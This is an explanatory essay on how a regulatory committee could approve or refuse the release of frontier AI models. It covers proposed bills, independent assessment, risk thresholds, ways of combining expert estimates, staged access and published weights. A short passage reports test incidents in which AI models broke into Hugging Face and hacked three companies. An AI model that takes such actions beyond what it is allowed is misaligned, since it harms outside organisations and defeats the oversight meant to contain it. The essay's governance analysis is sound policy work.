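In the process that Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer writes a safety case, an independent party reviews it, and a decision-maker, such as a board of directors or a regulator, decides whether to accept it. Some regulators of nuclear plants, petrochemical sites and railways already must approve a safety case before they license a company to build or operate. Several proposals would bring something similar to AI.

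### Proposals for approval before release

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) calls one version "release gate regulation". A regulator would look at independent tests of a high-risk model and decide whether to authorise its release. If the tests did not show that the model was acceptably safe, the regulator could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.

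A more detailed plan, *Certified Safe* (2024), copies the way the US Federal Aviation Administration approves new types of aircraft. It would cover any model that a company plans to train with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which was more than any model had used at the time. A new federal agency would have to approve the project at several stages, including one before training starts. For most projects, a board of independent machine-learning experts and agency officials would check the company's material at each stage and make the final decision. The agency would list the requirements a model must meet before release, and the company would plan experiments to test each one. A model that passed would get a card stating the conditions of its use.

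*Certified Safe* also compares AI with the American drug industry of 1937, when a company sold a liquid medicine that it had checked only for flavour, appearance and smell. The medicine contained a poison, and more than 100 people died. Congress then made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but gave the FDA only 60 days to object. In 1962 Congress extended the deadline to 180 days and required clinical trials of effectiveness.

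Some of the bills before Congress would also require approval. One, by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would have the National Security Agency review powerful models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A framework from Representative Pramila Jayapal would license companies as well as models. AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, renewed every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). As of early December, lawmakers had not agreed on which of these ideas to adopt, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

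The US government has influenced some releases without such a law. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI first gave its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, and the government cleared them for a broad launch in July 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Senator Adam Schiff's licensing bill would in effect formalise this practice. In August, Schiff and four other Democratic senators pressed the administration to explain its unpredictable oversight and opaque standards, according to the Office of Sen. Warner (2026). A committee with a published procedure would therefore replace private negotiation between companies and officials, as well as some of the discretion of company executives.

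### From the proposals to a procedure

These proposals mostly concern who may refuse a release and what the company must show first. They are less specific about how a group of experts should reach a decision when the evidence conflicts, which health committees have much more experience doing.

| Step | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|
| A team outside the company assesses the model | AI proposals; the academic groups that work for NICE |
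| Limits fixed in advance settle the clear cases | Inferred from the US institute's old voting rule and from work on risk thresholds |
| Members write down private probabilities, discuss them and estimate again | Inferred from Delphi and the IDEA protocol |
| Members vote separately, and all at once, on whether the risk is acceptable | Inferred from the US institute's separate votes and the FDA's voting procedure |
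| The committee publishes its reasons and any dissents | Inferred from NICE's guidance and the FDA's transcripts |
| The release has conditions and a review date | AI proposals; NICE's funding for a limited period |
| Someone scores the members' forecasts | Inferred from the studies of central banks |

The AI literature therefore supports the outside tests, the power to refuse and the conditions. The middle steps are inferred from medicine and experiments on groups, and the full procedure has no track record.

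### An independent assessment, and when to start it

The assessors would run their own tests and write their own estimate of the risk before seeing the company's. The committee could then see where the two estimates differ, as a NICE committee can. If the assessors only checked the company's report, they would be more likely to accept its assumptions.

The company should not choose or pay the assessors directly, because an assessor who wants more work has a reason to give favorable assessments. A regulator could collect a fee from every developer and assign the assessors itself. Assessors can still come to favor the industry more gradually, since many people who understand these models have worked for an AI company or hope to. The FRONTIER Act, one of the pending bills, would have the Government Accountability Office report every year on whether auditors remain independent of the industry,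 according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Those reports would help expose a loss of independence, but they would not increase the supply of experts.

Politicians can capture a committee too. The James Madison Institute, which favours voluntary testing, warns that a government with coercive power could block models to extract political concessions. Fixed terms, several appointing bodies and published criteria would make this harder, but they would not stop a government willing to replace the members, as Kennedy did with the vaccine committee. The lawsuit that followed left the United States without a working vaccine committee, so even a successful legal challenge is a poor remedy when models are waiting for a decision.

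A review just before release may also come too late. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face began during a test in July 2026 and that one of the two models involved was an internal prototype. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during tests that were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner.

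The best reply is to assess models earlier. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would require tests before a company uses a model internally. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed risk assessments before training or internal use, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model helps build its successor. By contrast, the AI Kill Switch Act covers only systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed out that the Hugging Face breach began during such a test.

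An earlier gate would still not cover incidents during testing, which is when both July incidents happened. A committee that is unsure about a model will ask for more testing, and testing a dangerous model is itself risky. The rules would therefore have to cover how securely assessors and companies run their tests. They would also depend on companies reporting that a model exists, which is why *Certified Safe* recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers.

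### Limits that settle the clear cases

A committee doesn't need to discuss every model. The regulator could set two limits in advance, say a 0.1% and a 5% probability of catastrophe. It would approve models below the lower limit, refuse those above the upper one, and send the rest to the committee. Similarly, the US institute's panels once voted only on treatments in a middle range.

Risk estimates are too uncertain to apply such limits to a best guess. If the assessors' 90% range runs from 0.05% to 6%, it includes both limits. A safer rule would allow release without a meeting only if the top of the range is below 0.1%, and refusal without a meeting only if the bottom is above 5%. Few powerful models would meet either condition today, so most would need a committee meeting.

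Comparing capabilities could decide more cases. A model could be released if it is no better at dangerous tasks than a reference model already on general release and has safeguards at least as strong. The reference model would have to stay the same for some time, because if each model only had to be similar to the one before it, ten small changes could add up to a large one that no committee had considered.

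Sorting cases this way is also the best response to the shortage of experts. Suppose companies submit 30 models a year, and each takes two weeks of each member's time. A seven-member committee would need 420 working weeks to review them all, which is the full-time work of about nine people. If the limits settled 22 of the 30, reviewing the other eight would take 112 weeks, or about two and a half people. Company researchers could answer the committee's questions without voting, and some members could come from computer security or public health. But no procedure can produce more experts quickly, and Gottheimer says outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

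### What a delay costs

Gottheimer and Lawler's bill would give the NSA 30 days to review a model, which could be extended once by another 30. If the government missed its deadline, the company could release the model. This protects companies from an agency that never decides, but it also allows a release when the agency is overwhelmed, which may be when the model is hardest to evaluate. A better default might be to limit access to vetted users until the committee decides.

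Suppose a model is useful for nine months before a better one replaces it. A 60-day review would then lose about 22% of the model's benefit. If a catastrophe would be 99 times as bad as the whole benefit is good, the review is worth the delay if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by at least about 0.22 percentage points. That is a small reduction, so a short review is easy to justify for a model with a serious chance of causing a catastrophe. Companies also accept delays of about this length for their own reasons. Amodei said that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

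The argument is weaker for an update that repairs a dangerous flaw, because delaying it adds to the risk. Companies could release such updates immediately and submit them for review afterwards. That exemption would need policing, because a company could describe a capability improvement as a repair.

### Seven members and one model

A hypothetical model is very good at hacking and runs on its developer's computers. The assessors' range lies between the two limits, so the case goes to a committee of seven.

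Members first need an unambiguous question, such as "What is the probability that general release, with these safeguards, will cause a catastrophe within a year?" The regulator would define "catastrophe" in advance, for instance as an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Each member reads the file and privately writes down a probability, a range and their main reasons. The chair then shows everyone the estimates without names.

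Suppose the first estimates are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 1.2, 2, 6 and 9%. In the discussion, the two most worried members learn that the company checks the identity of anyone who wants to use the hacking functions. The three least worried learn from a hospital security specialist that many hospitals take months to install security updates. Members then make second private estimates of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.5, 2 and 4%. The estimates are closer together because some members learned facts they had lacked, which is a better sign than if members had simply moved towards the middle.

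Suppose a catastrophe would do 99 times as much harm as a successful release does good. The approval threshold, L / (L + B), is then 99 / 100, so release is justified only if the probability of a catastrophe is below 1%.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, contains a similar test but does not use a ratio. It defines acceptable mitigation as mitigation sufficient to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

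Whether the seven estimates are below 1% depends on how the committee combines them:

| Rule | Result | Release? |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.8% | Yes |
| Majority of members below 1% | 4 of 7 | Yes |
| Mean | 1.3% | No |
| Mean without the highest and lowest | 1.02% | No |

Anyone who knew the estimates could get either verdict by choosing the rule, so the regulator has to fix it beforehand.

The mean is the better choice if the members seem equally likely to be right, because expected harm rises in proportion to the probability. The median would stay at 0.8% even if the three most worried members had all said 30%. But with the mean, a single member could block the release by writing down 7% or more, even if the other six said zero. The median is much harder to manipulate. A regulator could use the mean and require a written explanation from any member whose estimate alone changes the verdict.

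### A separate vote on acceptability

The ratio of 99 is a value judgement, and a legislature or minister has a better claim to set it than seven experts do. But a general ratio can't cover everything about a particular model, such as who would bear the harm, so members would also vote simultaneously, as FDA panels do, on whether the risk is acceptable.

The wording of that question matters as much as the rule for combining estimates. If all seven members accept the ratio and each votes on their own estimate, the result is 4 to 3 for release. If they are asked to use the committee's combined estimate, all seven should vote no with the mean of 1.3% and yes with the median of 0.8%. Asking them to use the combined estimate is better because it keeps disagreements about facts out of a vote on values. If the majority then votes against what the ratio implies, it should have to explain why.

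Critics can fairly object that nobody can tell a 0.8% risk of an unprecedented event from a 1.3% risk. Checking which figure was right would take more than 2,000 comparable releases. The best reply is that words such as "very unlikely" are just as uncertain, while numbers at least show when one member's estimate of the risk of catastrophe is twenty times another's. A committee can also publish its range of estimates and say whether the verdict would change within it. Here it would, and no method of combining the estimates can change that. In such a case, the committee has reason to look for an option that does well across the whole range.

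### More options than yes and no

A company can give a model only to vetted users, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, or release it to everyone with identity checks and monitoring. It can also start with vetted users and widen access later. The following figures for the imaginary model are invented, with the benefit of general release set at 1 and the harm of a catastrophe at 99.

| Option | Benefit | Probability of catastrophe | Expected value |
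|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| General release | 1 | 1.33% | −0.33 |
| General release with extra checks and monitoring | 0.9 | 0.8% | +0.10 |
| Vetted users only | 0.3 | 0.1% | +0.20 |
| Vetted users first, then general release | 0.82 | 0.47% | +0.35 |
| Publication of the weights | 1.2 | 3% | −1.81 |

A committee that could only say yes or no would refuse this model and lose the benefit of three better options.

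Staged access does best here because of the assumption that the preview takes a quarter of the model's useful life and exposes two-thirds of the dangers that would lead to a catastrophe. If the preview exposed less than about 40% of them, staged access would be worse than refusal. Vetted users are good at finding technical flaws and can repair their own systems before attackers get the model. But they are chosen because they are unlikely to misuse it, so a preview without incident is weak evidence about what criminals would do.

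### Why published weights are different

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds. A company that keeps the weights on its own computers can add safeguards, block a user or switch the model off. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it had to disable both models, according to the Office of Sen. Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026).

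Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, run the model elsewhere, and train out its safeguards. The company can't force people to delete their copies, and those who want to misuse the model are the most likely to ignore a recall. Scheduling a later review is therefore of little use, because the committee can no longer act on what it learns. Before release, it has to judge everything people might do with the model, including with tools that don't exist yet.

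The table gives publication the highest figure because researchers can study a published model freely and no government can cut users off overnight, as happened in June. A committee could allow a hosted release first and consider publication later, when defences have improved. Theft of the model would defeat that plan, so *Certified Safe* would also require secure data centres before training begins.

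### Rivals outside the committee's reach

Schiff, like Anthropic, argues that companies that hold back alone risk falling behind, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. Legally requiring review solves this problem among companies in one country, because a company that is refused release no longer loses the market to a domestic rival that skipped the review.

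Foreign developers are harder to regulate. A country can require approval for any model sold on its territory, but it can't easily stop people from downloading weights published elsewhere. Belfield suggests barring countries without a certified regulatory system from importing advanced chips. That would take years of diplomacy, and it would not affect chips that a country already has or can make itself.

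Until then, the committee could estimate the risk with and without the release, given what rivals already offer. If a similar model is freely available, refusing the release may prevent little harm. Members should still publish the total risk as well as the difference between the two estimates. No design for a national committee removes this objection.

### Reasons, secrecy and conditions

The committee would publish its combined estimate, the spread of individual estimates, the vote, and the reasons on both sides. Dissenters should say whether they disagree about the probability or about how much risk to accept, since new evidence might settle only the first kind of disagreement.

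Some evidence has to stay secret because describing how to defeat a safeguard would help attackers. Oortwijn and colleagues advise health bodies that a procedure can be transparent even when its outputs are confidential, if the public knows who takes part, what interests they have declared and how they work. An AI committee could put sensitive evidence in a confidential annex and publish it once the company has fixed the flaws. This would improve on the June order, in which the government cited a security concern without disclosing it. But outsiders still could not check a verdict based mainly on the annex, and would have to trust the members.

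Conditions should state what happens if something goes wrong. For the imaginary model, access could again be limited to vetted users within a day if testers find a general way around the safeguards. The approval could also expire after six months, or earlier if the company connects the model to powerful new tools. Expiry should restrict access automatically, because otherwise a busy committee could let the review date pass and leave access unchanged.

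### Scoring the forecasts

Catastrophes are too rare to show which members judge well, so members should also forecast questions that will soon have clear answers. They could estimate the chance that outside testers will defeat the safeguards within 60 days, or that the model will pass a specified hacking test by the review date.

A common way to score such forecasts is to square the gap between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If testers do defeat the safeguards, a member who said 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and one who said 20% scores 0.64. *Certified Safe* proposes requiring companies to predict a model's abilities at several points during training, and the same method could score those predictions.

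If the company, the assessors and the committee all recorded their forecasts, researchers could test whether the committee's forecasts are more accurate than the analysis it receives. They should include models that the committee refused, which assessors can keep testing in secure conditions. If members forecast poorly on safeguards and hacking tests, that would be a reason to rely on the assessors' numbers instead, though accurate forecasts would not prove that members can predict a catastrophe.
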